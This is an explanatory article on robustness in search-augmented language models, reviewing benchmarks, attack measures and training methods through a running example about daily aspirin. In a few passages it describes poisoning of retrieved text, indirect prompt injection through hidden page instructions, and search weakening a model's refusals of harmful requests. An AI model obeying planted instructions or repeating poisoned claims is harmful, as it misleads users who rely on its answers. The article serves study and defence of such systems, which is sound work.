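# Robustness in search-augmented language models: what it means, which safeguards are proposed and what remains unsolved

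## Search-augmented models and the call to make them robust

A search-augmented language model retrieves text from a search engine or document database and uses it, together with the question, to generate an answer. A language model without search relies on what it learned in training. Researchers call this parametric knowledge because it is stored in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This knowledge ends where the training data end. Retrieved text keeps the model current, but very often nobody has vouched for its reliability.

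The case for search is strong wherever facts change. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) tested models without search on 500 questions, a quarter of which had answers that change within a year or less. On questions about fast-changing or recent facts, OpenAI's GPT-4 never got more than 15% right, and making a model larger did not reliably help. Adding Google results to GPT-4's input raised its accuracy over all the questions by 49 percentage points under the stricter of two scoring rules, which gives no credit to an answer with any invented or outdated detail. Newer models have since replaced these, but they too cannot learn from training about events that happen after it ends.

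Since then, models have taken over more of the searching. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) traces this shift from WebGPT (2021) and ReAct (2023), early systems in which a model could call a search engine and read web pages while it reasoned, to a large number of successors in 2025. Many current systems are search agents, in which the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop.

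### From question to answer

Suppose that a woman of 62, in good health, asks whether she should start taking an aspirin every day to prevent a heart attack.

At the query stage, the model decides whether to search and what words to use. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the manual for Claude's search function, Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data. It answers directly when the request draws on stable knowledge, such as established facts. The aspirin question looks like settled medicine, but the official advice changed in 2022. A model that treats the question as settled will answer from memory, so safeguards on retrieved text can't help. If the model does search, it writes one or more queries, such as "daily aspirin prevent first heart attack over 60". Claude typically uses one to three searches for a single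 fact and can use ten or more for a comparison.

The retrieval stage covers fetching, ranking and screening. The search engine returns a handful of pages in order of rank, and the system may remove some of them. Developers who build on Claude can supply a list of permitted or blocked sites. In newer versions of the search tool, Claude also writes and runs a small program that filters the results before they enter its input. Anthropic presents this filter as a way to keep relevant material and reduce processing, not as a check on whether pages are true.

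A good search result here would be the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022), which recommends against starting low-dose aspirin at 60 or over to prevent a first heart attack or stroke. In trials, aspirin lowered the odds of a non-fatal heart attack by 12% and raised the odds of major gastrointestinal bleeding by 58%, with no significant effect on deaths. A search snippet that included only the 12% figure would be accurate but would mislead the woman.

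At the answer stage the model reads the documents, writes a reply, cites its sources and, in some systems, checks the result. The woman should learn that she is better off not starting because of the risk of bleeding, and that the advice differs for people who have already had a heart attack. In the system that Google sells with its Gemini models, each citation links a specific part of the answer to a web address, so she could check that part against its source. Vu and colleagues labelled each search result with its source and date and arranged the results chronologically. They found that both the number of documents and their order affected whether the answer was correct.

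Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Search Goes Wrong*, put the whole process into two lines. Given a query q, the system retrieves a set D of k documents:

R(q) → D = {d1, d2, ..., dk}

The model M then writes the answer r from the query and the documents together:

r = M(q, D)

Without search, the second line would read r = M(q). Everything that search adds, good or bad, enters through D, so anyone who can get a page into D supplies part of the model's input. The notation simplifies in two ways. It uses q for both the user's words and the search engine query, which can differ considerably. It also shows only one round of search, while a search agent runs several, with each new query depending on the documents it has already read. A misleading page found early can therefore also steer later searches.

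### Curated collections and the open web

Much depends on where D comes from. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) retrieves documents for a question and places them in the model's input. In its classic form, the documents come from a corpus that someone selects and maintains. A hospital, for instance, might load its own treatment guidelines. Ou and colleagues note that such a collection is often costly to build and needs continuous maintenance. However, its owner can audit and correct it. When the Task Force replaced its 2016 advice on aspirin in 2022, the hospital could have deleted the old document so that it would no longer be retrieved.

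Nobody has that power over the open web. Pages appear, change and vanish, and a search company ranks them by rules that the model's user cannot see. The same question can produce a different D each time. According to Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026), the cancer charity Eve Appeal ran the same search repeatedly on Google and found that the AI-written summary changed, drawing on different sources each time. Checking one answer therefore does not verify later answers to the same question. Limiting search to a list of permitted sites brings it closer to a curated corpus, but excludes whatever those sites leave out, and the developer still cannot control changes to their pages.

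### Accidents and attacks

Retrieved text can cause errors even when nobody intends to mislead. Irrelevant text is dangerous when it is nearly relevant. *Trump's Aspirin Use and Doctors' Recommendations* (2026), an article from FactCheck.org, confirms that doctors recommend low-dose aspirin to people who have already had a cardiovascular event. A page written for heart-attack survivors may share almost every keyword with the woman's question and give the opposite advice. A page on whether to keep taking aspirin can also mislead, because the US Preventive Services Task Force considers the benefit of continuing separately from the benefit of starting.

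Other text is outdated. In its 2016 statement, the Task Force recommended starting aspirin for many people in their fifties and left the decision to the individual for people aged 60 to 69 with a ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease of at least 10%. The statement came from a reputable body and reflected the evidence of its day, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it except its date.

Sources can also conflict. A search on daily aspirin in early 2026 might have returned the Task Force's advice alongside news reports that President Trump, then 79, took 325 milligrams a day to maintain his cardiovascular health, according to his physician. Users may also still believe the old advice. Nearly five years after American cardiologists dropped routine aspirin for healthy adults over 70, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 48% of US adults still thought the benefits outweighed the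 risks for most people. Someone who believes this may ask which dose to take, so the search starts from a mistaken premise. The models that Vu and colleagues tested in 2023 did badly on questions with false premises.

Such errors can cause harm even without an attacker. The Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that a Google summary wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts called "really dangerous". Google has described its summaries as helpful and reliable.

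An attack differs in that someone chooses the text with the system in mind. Poisoning means placing false or harmful text where a system is likely to retrieve it. Researchers began a mild version of this in 2024. Tangermann's *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* describes how a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg made up a skin condition, "bixonimania", and uploaded two fake studies of it to a preprint server, where researchers post papers before peer review. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts that chatbots then began to present the condition as real. They may have picked it up in training or through search. Screening search results would not correct a falsehood that is already in a model's parameters.

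Indirect prompt injection differs from poisoning in that it uses instructions rather than false facts. A page about aspirin might contain a line, invisible to human visitors, that instructs any model reading it to recommend a certain product, and the model may follow that instruction as if it came from the user. This can happen because the model receives the user's question and the retrieved page as text in a single input.

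A harmful request is a problem even if every page is trustworthy and the search engine works perfectly, because the user is asking for something the system should not help to find. The search query itself can be unsafe whatever the final answer contains, so *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) rates the harmlessness of each search query as well as that of the whole response.

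The last problem is harmful citations. The woman's answer might be sound in every sentence and still link to a page full of abuse or quack cures. Ou and colleagues adopt a three-level scheme from Luo and colleagues, who had measured the safety risks of AI search engines. Response risk means the answer's own text is harmful, citation risk means a page it links to is harmful, and combined risk means both are. Harmful citations can be accidental or deliberate.

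Showing that a model is robust to accidents requires different evidence from showing that it is robust to attacks. A developer can estimate how often accidents happen by sampling ordinary questions, but a low average failure rate gives little assurance against an attacker, who looks for cases the safeguard misses. Defending against one also does not prevent the other. For example, a filter that caught every malicious page on the web would still let through the 2016 aspirin statement, which isn't malicious.

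### The call for robust search models

In *When Search Goes Wrong*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Ou and colleagues tested four commercial search models: two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and two of Google's Gemini Flash. In most of the failures they found, the text of the answer was harmless and the problem lay only in the pages it cited. Conventional safety tests, which check only the answer, would have missed these failures. From this they infer "the necessity of the development of robust search models", and in their lay summary they ask for "more reliable and secure web-connected AI systems".

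Ou and colleagues deliberately looked for failures, so their result shows what a determined tester can elicit but gives little indication of how often an ordinary user would meet a harmful link. Two automatic detectors judged the pages, and a page counted as harmful if either one flagged it, which catches more harmful pages but also produces more false alarms. The tested models have also aged. Google now lists Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 3.8 Flash among its models that can search, although it still lists the two older Gemini generations from the test.

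A larger limitation is that the test counted only harassment, hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence as harm, so a system that cited the 2016 aspirin statement to a woman of 62 would have passed. Ou and colleagues call for robust search models in general, but the evidence covers only one part of what can go wrong, and they do not define "robust".

Ou and colleagues suggest three safeguards but have not tried them out. The first is to screen both the web addresses and the content of pages before the system cites them. They admit that checking every page thoroughly would delay the answer, and they call designing a filter that is both light and effective an essential challenge. The second is to fine-tune the models, that is, to train them further, on adversarial queries of the kind that exposed the failures. They note that this could make the models less useful. A model trained to be cautious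 with risky-looking questions may also become cautious with innocent ones, probably including questions about drugs and doses. The third is to build automated adversarial testing into the way companies deploy their models, so that it runs continuously. They mention no drawback to this. Continuous testing suits a web that changes daily, but somebody still has to repair the failures it finds.

Other researchers would put the main safeguard elsewhere, and there are now five views. One is that the model should learn to weigh what it reads, so that it prefers the Task Force's 2022 statement to the 2016 one when it has both. Another is that unsafe searches should be stopped at the query, before the system fetches anything. Some researchers would keep bad sources out of D, as the screening proposal would. Others accept that bad pages will get in and want to prevent any single document from determining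 the answer. Still others would check the finished answer and sometimes withhold it (abstention) when the evidence is missing or too weak. The old aspirin statement could get past several of these safeguards. A list of trusted sites will not exclude it, because the Task Force keeps archived versions on its own website. Other pages written in good faith may repeat it, so a majority of documents can be wrong. An answer that quotes it accurately will also pass a check against its source.

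## What robustness means for a system that retrieves

Ou and colleagues left "robust" undefined, but researchers who do define it use it for at least four properties. They may call a system robust if searching doesn't make its answers worse, if it handles retrieved text correctly given its existing knowledge, if attackers can't manipulate it, or if it refuses harmful requests as reliably with search as without. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a February 2025 survey by Ni, Liu and colleagues, found no widely used benchmark for robustness. Several groups have since built benchmarks, each around its own definition.

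### Retrieval does no harm

At a minimum, a system should do as well with search as without it. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, turned this into a measure and added two more, for the number of documents and for their order. They write f(q, k, o) for the correctness of the system's answer to question q when it receives k documents in order o, and f(q, 0) for its correctness without documents. The no-degradation rate is the share of all combinations in which the answer with retrieval is at least as good as the answer without:

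NDR = (1/Z) Σq Σk Σo 1[ f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0) ]

The term 1[...] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it fails. Z is the number of terms in the sum, so the result is an average. Retrieval size robustness compares each number of documents with every smaller number tested:

RSR = (1/Z) Σq Σi>1 Σo 1[ f(q, ki, o) ≥ f(q, kj, o) for every j < i ]

Retrieval order robustness depends on how much the result varies when the same documents arrive in a different order:

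ROR = (1/Z) Σq Σk ( 1 − 2σo[ f(q, k, o) ] )

Here σo is the standard deviation across orders. It cannot exceed 0.5, so doubling it puts the score between 0 and 1. If the system answers a question correctly in two of three orders, the question scores only about 0.06.

Cao and colleagues drew 1,500 questions from three public datasets and retrieved passages from Wikipedia with two search methods, one based on matching words and one on similarity of meaning. They tested eleven models from 2024 and early 2025, giving them between 5 and 100 passages in the search method's order, in reverse order or shuffled. They also compared three prompting strategies. The plain strategy put all the passages in the prompt. In the second, the model drafted an answer from its own knowledge, then received the draft along with the passages. In the third, the model picked out the relevant passages before answering.

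With plain prompting, every model scored above 80% on all three measures, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Cao and colleagues call these results surprisingly good and conclude that developers can use retrieval without worrying much about the number or order of documents. They warn, however, that the remaining failures matter in high-stakes fields. Drafting an answer first made models more robust but limited how much they gained from retrieval.

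These percentages are easy to misread because a question that the model gets wrong without search cannot get worse, so it always counts in the model's favour. A model that answers 30% of questions correctly without search can't have a no-degradation rate below 70%, and one that gets everything wrong, with or without documents, scores 100% on all three measures. Some larger models scored lower than smaller ones because they answered more questions correctly without search, which left more answers that could get worse.

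The loss is clearer as a share of the answers the model had right before searching. In *NoteVQA* (2026), a benchmark of 252 real-life questions about images, search corrected 33 wrong answers and spoiled 28 right ones. That works out to a no-degradation rate of 89%, but the system lost 31% of the answers it originally had right. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on two runs. Even so, the net gain of five answers leaves out most of the changes that occurred with search.

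The good scores also depend on the documents. Wikipedia passages are often irrelevant to a question but seldom false, and Cao and colleagues deliberately left out planted falsehoods. To control the errors, *RAGStress* (Yang, Ma and Du, 2026) turned multiple-choice exam questions into short reference articles and had a language model write damaged versions. It tested five models on 700 questions. With clean articles, every model got at least 98.6% right. When all the retrieved articles asserted a plausible wrong answer, every model did worse than it had without retrieval. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell only from 78.6% to 74.7%, but Qwen3-32B, an open model that had scored higher than Opus without retrieval, fell from 83.1% to 29.9%.

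Articles that stayed on topic but contained nothing useful lowered the models' scores by at most 5 points. Fluent, relevant text that was wrong did more harm. The conditions were artificial, since the clean articles practically contain the answer key and a single model wrote all the errors, so the comparison between kinds of error is more trustworthy than the exact percentages. The comparison still shows that whether "retrieval does no harm" holds depends on both the model and the collection, and that a good score on Wikipedia doesn't carry over to a source with more falsehoods.

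### Right behaviour given what the model knows

A no-degradation rate doesn't distinguish a wrong answer from "I don't know". *RARE* (Zeng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard. If the model can answer a question correctly without retrieval, it must stay correct whatever it retrieves. If it can't, it must answer correctly when the documents contain the answer and decline when they don't.

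| What the documents contain | The model can answer unaided | The model cannot answer unaided |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, in its original wording | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| The answer, reworded | Correct answer | Correct answer |
| The same passage with the answer removed | Correct answer, from its own knowledge | Decline |
| Whatever a real search returns | Correct answer | Correct answer if it is there, otherwise decline |

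The same rules apply when the question contains a typing error, a synonym, different grammar or an irrelevant addition. A system's overall score is the share of all question-document pairs in which it behaves as the table requires. Zeng and colleagues also report separate scores for altered questions with the right passage, for altered documents with the original question, and for the top three passages from each of three real search methods.

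They generated 48,322 questions automatically from company filings, economic surveys and reports on US housing programmes, choosing recent documents so that models could not answer from memory. They tested nine models on 6,000 of these questions, half of which required combining facts from different passages. Overall scores ran from 0.422 for GPT-4.1-mini to 0.566 for Qwen3-14B, far below the figures Cao and colleagues reported. Larger models usually scored higher, but Qwen3-14B beat the 32-billion-parameter version of the same model. All nine scored lower on altered documents (0.363 to 0.506) than on altered questions (0.549 to 0.645).

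In the results from Zeng and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini scored lower on real search results than on altered documents, although the paper describes altered documents as the weakest point for every model. The scores also reflect ordinary reading ability as well as robustness. Even with the right passage in the input, the best model failed on more than a third of the altered questions.

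The prompt causes a more serious problem. It told models to answer strictly from the documents and to return "no such info" if the question was unrelated to them. Suppose a model can give a company's revenue from its training, and it receives the passage with the figure removed. Under the table it should give the figure, but under the prompt it should decline, so a model that follows the prompt is marked wrong. Such instructions can have a large effect. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) showed five models a false statement and then asked a question about it. The models repeated the falsehood nearly every time when told to use only the document, but in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model, when told to use their own knowledge. Some of the low scores for altered documents may therefore be due to the prompt.

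The rule requires a model to stay correct when the documents are wrong, but Zeng and colleagues tested this only by rewording documents or deleting the answer from them. They planted no false answers, so their scores are little help in judging the case where Yang and colleagues found the greatest damage.

### Resistance to attack

Researchers who study attacks usually mean something else again by robustness. Ni and colleagues count resistance to irrelevant or mistaken text as reliability and put deliberate attacks under safety. The usual measure for attacks, according to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), is the attack success rate, which researchers report alongside accuracy:

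attack success rate = cases in which the bad outcome occurs / cases attacked

Depending on the attack, the bad outcome may be a false answer that the attacker chose in advance or obedience to an instruction hidden in a page. Yang and colleagues cite a success rate above 90% for PoisonedRAG, a 2024 attack that plants passages optimised for particular questions. A high rate proves that the system is vulnerable, but other attacks might still succeed when the rate is low. The rate also needs a baseline, because a system that often gives the chosen wrong answer without any attack will seem easier to manipulate than it is.

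A certificate avoids dependence on the attacks that a tester happens to think of. In the notation of the previous section, D is the set of retrieved documents and M(q, D) the answer. A system has certified robustness on question q against m bad documents if someone can prove that

M(q, D′) is acceptable for every D′ that differs from D in at most m documents.

The proof covers anything an attacker might write in those m documents, but not an attacker who controls m + 1. It usually depends on a system that reads documents separately before combining the results. Developers report the share of questions for which the proof succeeds, which is a lower bound on the system's performance under attack. The attack success rate gives an upper bound, because the worst possible attack is at least as damaging as the attacks tried. The gap between the two bounds can be wide.

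### Safety kept

A model that refuses a dangerous request may comply once it can search. The fourth property is that search should not weaken refusals. To measure it, a tester puts the same harmful requests to the system with search off and with search on:

loss of refusals = share refused without search − share refused with search

If a model refuses 95 of 100 harmful requests unaided and 80 with search, its refusal rate has fallen by 15 percentage points. As with accuracy, it is better to compare results request by request, because new refusals can hide lost ones in the overall rate. The test set also needs harmless requests, since a system that refuses everything will show no loss.

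*Retrieved But Not Reliable* cites two 2025 papers by Yu and co-authors for the finding that adding retrieval can reduce refusals. It attributes this to models relying more on combining outside evidence and less on their own safety policies. *When Retrieval Helps* (2026) tested another part of safety, using mental-health questions designed to provoke unsafe or undesirable replies. A version of the model that always searched failed more often than one that never did, mainly through therapy-related failures and unwarranted assumptions. A version that searched for only 7.5% of the questions did no worse than the one without search. Because the test didn't count refusals, it supports the broader concern that search can make a model's behaviour less safe, but it is only indirect evidence that search reduces refusals of harmful requests.

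### A worked example

Suppose that a tester puts 100 factual questions to a system. Without search the model answers 20 correctly and 80 wrongly. With search, the results are these:

| Group of questions | Number | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model could answer unaided | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Model could not, and the documents contain the answer | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Model could not, and the documents lack the answer | 50 | 0 | 45 | 5 |
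| All questions | 100 | 30 | 65 | 5 |

Accuracy rose from 20% to 30%. The answer got worse on 10 questions, so the no-degradation rate is 90%, about as high as the best models in the study by Cao and colleagues. Under the rule in *RARE*, the system behaved correctly on 10 + 20 + 5 = 35 questions, a score of 35%. It lost half of its originally correct answers, and it nearly always made up an answer when the documents didn't help.

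A second system declines every question as soon as search is on. Its no-degradation rate is 80%, because it loses the 20 answers it had without search. Its score under the rule in *RARE* is 50%, because declining was right for the last 50 questions. It therefore beats the first system on this measure without answering anything. If an attacker plants a false answer to every question and the first system repeats 60 of them, its attack success rate is 60%, while the second system's is zero. None of the 100 questions is a harmful request, so the test doesn't measure whether either system refuses such requests.

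The pattern in the first system is realistic. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested models of up to 7 billion parameters. The largest could answer 18.5% of the questions unaided. When it received ordinary search results, its accuracy on these questions fell by 51.2 percentage points, while on the other 81.5% it rose by 8.0 points. The net effect was

0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = 6.5 − 9.5 = −3.0 points.

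Search made this model less accurate overall, but its answers got worse on only 9.5% of questions, which gives a no-degradation rate of 90.5%. Even when passages were chosen because they contained the answer, accuracy fell by 41.6 points on the questions the model could already answer without search. Larger models are better at using passages, so the loss may not be the same size for them, but a model of any size can have a high no-degradation rate and still be less accurate overall with search.

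### Where the definitions conflict

Some of the four properties conflict with each other. For example, a model might refuse a request for instructions to make a poison, but give accurate instructions when it can search. A tester who scores only correctness would record this change as an improvement, even though one who counts refusals would record it as a failure.

Order robustness scores can also penalise sensible behaviour. If results normally arrive ranked or sorted by date, a system can reasonably treat a result's position as a clue to its quality or age. That system will change some of its answers when a tester shuffles the results, which lowers its score.

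The most serious conflict arises when a model's knowledge may be out of date. Under the rule in *RARE*, a model should keep its own answer if that answer is correct and otherwise rely on the documents. A tester can apply this rule because they have the right answers, but the model doesn't have them. A model trained mainly on text from before 2022 might tell a woman of 62 that starting aspirin is a decision for her and her doctor. It may have learned this outdated advice as firmly as facts that are still true. If it keeps this answer after retrieving the 2022 statement, it does the same thing that the rule would reward if the answer were still right and the retrieved page were false.

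At present, models mostly yield to the text they are given. Jeripity Venkata gave models 450 factual questions, each preceded by one sentence asserting a wrong answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first stated their own answer, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and models gave way less often on well-known subjects. Every sentence in the test was false, so the results cannot distinguish a model that accepts true and false corrections alike from one that accepts only confident statements. Well-known facts can also be out of date, as the old advice on aspirin shows. A keynote text, *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), adds that whether a fact changes over time can affect which source a model should use.

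Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, argue that no fixed preference can resolve this. A simple case shows why. Take only questions on which the document and the model disagree and exactly one of them is right. Let π be the share in which the document is right, and score a correct answer +1 and a wrong one −1. A system that always follows the document scores on average

π − (1 − π) = 2π − 1,

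and one that always keeps its own answer scores 1 − 2π. If documents are right 90% of the time, following them scores 0.8 and ignoring them −0.8. If they are right 30% of the time, following them scores −0.4 and ignoring them 0.4. Both policies are straight lines when plotted against π, and each is best on only one side of π = 0.5. Pham Van and Tran prove the general version: any rule that ignores π gives a straight line, while the best achievable score is a curve that never falls below it.

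The obvious repair is to let the system react to how strongly the document and the model disagree. But the disagreement is just as strong when the document corrects an error as when it introduces one. By Bayes' rule, with E for whatever evidence the system has,

P(document right | E) / P(model right | E) = (prior odds) × P(E | document right) / P(E | model right).

If the evidence is equally likely in both cases, the last fraction is 1 and the system has only its prior odds, which depend on how often the document, rather than the model, is right in that setting. Pham Van and Tran checked this on a method that trusts the document more as disagreement grows. When the document was wrong, the average disagreement was 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly alone and 0.367 on those it couldn't, which is not a meaningful difference.

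They also ran thirteen existing methods on questions paired with both right and false documents, and scored each method by correct minus wrong answers per 100 questions. With one recent Qwen model, methods that follow the document, or let the model decide whether to, scored 64 to 72 with right documents and between −57 and −74 with false ones. Two methods that start from the model's memory scored −8 and −2 with false documents, but only 40 and 1 with right ones. The model's memory was also unreliable, since without documents it answered 43.4% of questions correctly and 44.6% wrongly.

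The argument assumes that someone can estimate π. A hospital that audits its guidelines might be able to, but on the open web π varies by topic, and an attacker can lower it for exactly the questions they care about. A policy of trusting documents also doesn't determine which document to trust. *BlindToChange* (2026) describes an experiment in which Ouyang and colleagues mixed outdated and current documents about the same facts. The outdated documents made answers worse even when the system had also retrieved the current ones.

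Resistance to attack has the same problem. A guarantee that no single document can change the answer protects the 62-year-old woman from a planted page about aspirin, but it would also have stopped the Task Force's new statement from changing the answer on the day it came out, when it was one document against years of older advice.

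## The view that the model should learn to weigh what it reads

A rule that limits the influence of any single document applies equally to the Task Force's new statement and a planted page. A model that could weigh each document on its merits would not need such a rule. It could give the statement more weight based on its recent date, its source (the body that issues the official advice) and the fact that it replaces the 2016 version. Researchers who take this view want to train models to do this, which puts the main safeguard at the answer stage.

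One argument for this is that only the model receives the question and all the documents together. A page that tells heart-attack survivors to take aspirin every day is accurate, so an accuracy filter would not remove it. The page misleads only someone like the healthy woman of 62, and the model has both the page and her question.

No one can remove all the unreliable pages from the web in advance, either. For *SafeSearch*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 1,000 questions that ordinary people might ask, and collected the top Google results. A language model judged that 380 of the 8,933 pages (4.3%) probably came from content farms, sites that publish shallow articles to attract search traffic. The researchers also put 1,000 yes-or-no health questions to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with and without search. Search changed 46 answers, mostly towards accepting risky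 treatments.

Newer models are also harder to mislead. In one part of the tests by Dong and colleagues, a planted page led GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, to give a harmful answer in 85.0% of cases, compared with 18.4% for GPT-5, released four months later. If this continues, a safeguard inside the model would improve with every release, without changes to the search system.

### Training on good and bad documents together

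The simplest method is to change the training examples. RetRobust, which Yoran and colleagues published in 2024, trains a model on questions paired with a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. The target is always the correct answer, so the model should learn to use the passages that help and ignore the others. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise

log pθ(a | q, D),

the log-probability of the correct answer a given the question q and the documents D. The model never learns directly which passages mattered. It has to infer this from many examples.

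Wei, Chen and Meng (2024), in *InstructRAG*, made that step explicit. They gave a model a question, its correct answer and the retrieved passages, and asked it to identify the useful passages and explain how they lead to the answer. They then trained the model to produce this explanation, r, instead of the bare answer:

log pθ(r | q, D).

After training, the model receives only the question and the passages, and writes an explanation that contains its answer. Llama-3-8B wrote the explanations it was then trained on, so nobody had to label passages by hand. Where at least one passage contained the correct answer, 98% of the explanations also did. Another variant avoids the compute needed for training by putting a few sample explanations in the prompt instead.

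Wei and colleagues compared the methods on five sets of questions, using Wikipedia as the corpus. The scores are percentages, all for Llama-3-8B:

| Method | PopQA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | ASQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 22.8 | 69.4 | 46.6 | 45.6 | 30.6 |
| Retrieval, no training | 62.3 | 71.4 | 56.8 | 43.4 | 40.0 |
| Retrieval, trained on correct answers | 61.0 | 73.9 | 56.6 | 56.1 | 43.8 |
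| RetRobust | 56.5 | 71.5 | 54.2 | 54.7 | 40.5 |
| InstructRAG, trained | 66.2 | 78.5 | 65.7 | 57.2 | 47.6 |

RetRobust helped greatly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where a question requires facts from several articles, but did worse than untrained retrieval on PopQA and Natural Questions. InstructRAG did best on all five datasets. Part of its lead comes from the scoring, which counts an answer as correct if it contains the expected words. A long explanation is more likely to contain them. When GPT-4o judged the answers to Natural Questions instead, InstructRAG's lead over ordinary training fell from 9.1 to 4.6 points.

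The method also helped the larger Llama-3-70B on TriviaQA. Retrieval had lowered the model's accuracy from 80.6% to 76.3%, and adding sample explanations to the prompt raised it to 81.2%.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) later reported less favourable results in *Where Does Robustness Live?*, which tested the released versions of both models on seven sets of questions. InstructRAG averaged 60.1%, the same as untrained retrieval. RetRobust averaged 56.1%, against 59.9% for untrained retrieval with the same underlying model. The InstructRAG version they used had been trained only on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where it gained 2.3 points. Wei and colleagues had found that InstructRAG transferred well to new kinds of question, so the two papers disagree about an ability that search agents need, because their users ask about many subjects.

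### Adapting selected parts of the network

Lee and colleagues think that earlier methods fail to separate the skill of stopping when the documents contain nothing useful from the skill of extracting an answer buried among distractions. Their method, NeuRIT, teaches the two skills separately and changes only part of the network.

It first looks for neurons, the network's small computing units, that respond to each kind of document. For about 400 training questions, Lee and colleagues gave the model a relevant document and an irrelevant one, and computed a score for each neuron:

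A = ( v(q, d) − v(q) ) × ∫₀¹ ∂P(y | q, d, vα)/∂vα dα

Here v(q) is the neuron's activation when the model reads only the question, and v(q, d) is its activation when document d is added. As α goes from 0 to 1, vα moves from v(q) to v(q, d). The first factor is the change that the document causes in the neuron, and the integral measures how strongly that change affects the probability of the output y. A neuron with a high score is therefore one through which the document influences the output. The researchers selected 100 neurons associated with relevant documents, 100 associated with irrelevant ones and 30 associated with both.

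Training then has two stages. The first updates only the neurons for irrelevant documents and teaches the model to end its output immediately when the documents are useless. The second updates all 230 neurons and the three layers, near the output, where the neurons for irrelevant documents and the shared neurons are most concentrated. It uses examples from GPT-4.1-mini to teach the model to write a summary that contains only the relevant evidence.

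NeuRIT raised Llama-3-8B's average over the seven sets from 60.1% to 66.3%, although the training used only one of them. Adding a separate program to re-rank the documents brought the average to 69.5%. NeuRIT also raised the averages of four other models with up to 14 billion parameters, but Lee and colleagues have not tried it on larger ones.

The individual neurons contributed little to this. On five of the sets, the full method averaged 68.5%, compared with 68.2% when the neurons were left out of the second stage but the three layers were still trained. Using randomly picked neurons to choose the layers gave 63.7%, so the choice of layers matters. However, this comparison doesn't rule out that training only the last few layers could work as well. The first stage alone gave 61.2%, slightly worse than untrained retrieval, because the model learned to stop even when the documents contained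 useful evidence.

A method that makes a model more suspicious could cost accuracy when the documents are good. Lee and colleagues tested this by separating the questions for which the retrieved documents contained the answer from those for which they did not:

| Method | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer in the documents** | | | |
| Untrained retrieval | 79.2 | 73.2 | 71.1 |
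| InstructRAG | 76.9 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| NeuRIT | 86.7 | 81.8 | 82.5 |
| **Answer not in the documents** | | | |
| Untrained retrieval | 20.4 | 15.2 | 17.5 |
| InstructRAG | 19.5 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| NeuRIT | 25.8 | 18.5 | 20.4 |

InstructRAG lost 2.3 points on Natural Questions when the documents contained the answer, and lost accuracy on all three sets when they did not. NeuRIT gained in every column. But the lower half of the table is an odd measure of NeuRIT's first stage, which teaches the model to decline. A model can only be correct there by answering from memory, so one that declined would score zero.

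The bad documents in these experiments were mostly irrelevant passages from Wikipedia. Learning to ignore them teaches a model to tell useful text from useless text, which is easier than telling true from false. In *RAGStress*, fluent false articles did far more damage than irrelevant ones.

### Which clues should count

To weigh sources well, a model has to respond to the right features of a document and ignore the rest. In *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do this. They kept the meaning of each passage but changed its style, whether a person or a language model had written it, the order of its sentences, its file format, or details such as the date and web address. For rewritten passages, a language model checked that the old and new versions implied each other.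 The robustness rate is the share of cases in which the model's answer stayed right or stayed wrong after the change.

Average accuracy can hide these changes. On questions it could answer unaided, Mistral-7B, a small open model, was right 73.0% of the time when given passages that contained the answer, and 73.4% of the time when the same passages were in simpler language. But the simpler language changed 7.7% of its answers from wrong to right and 7.3% from right to wrong, a total of 15%.

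Larger models were steadier. On cases chosen because two small models had failed them, DeepSeek-V3 scored between 93.6% and 96.5% on the five types of change. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained to reason at length before it answers, scored 83.3% to 87.5%. When the researchers asked another large model, Qwen2.5-72B, to write notes on the documents first, four of its five scores fell. These results suggest that longer reasoning is not enough, although the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer reasoning models may do better.

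Direct training worked better. Yang, Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer correctly when given either the original or the altered passage. With the better of two training methods, its lowest score on Bing pages, which it had not seen in training, rose from 87.5% to 94.5%.

However, this training could remove clues that the model needs. The study treats a page's date and web address as irrelevant to the answer, although Yang, Wu and colleagues note that dates can matter for time-sensitive questions. For the woman asking about aspirin, the date may be the only visible sign that the 2016 statement is outdated. A model that gave the same answer regardless of a passage's date and source would score 100% on that part of the test but could not prefer the newer statement.

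### The SafeSearch tests

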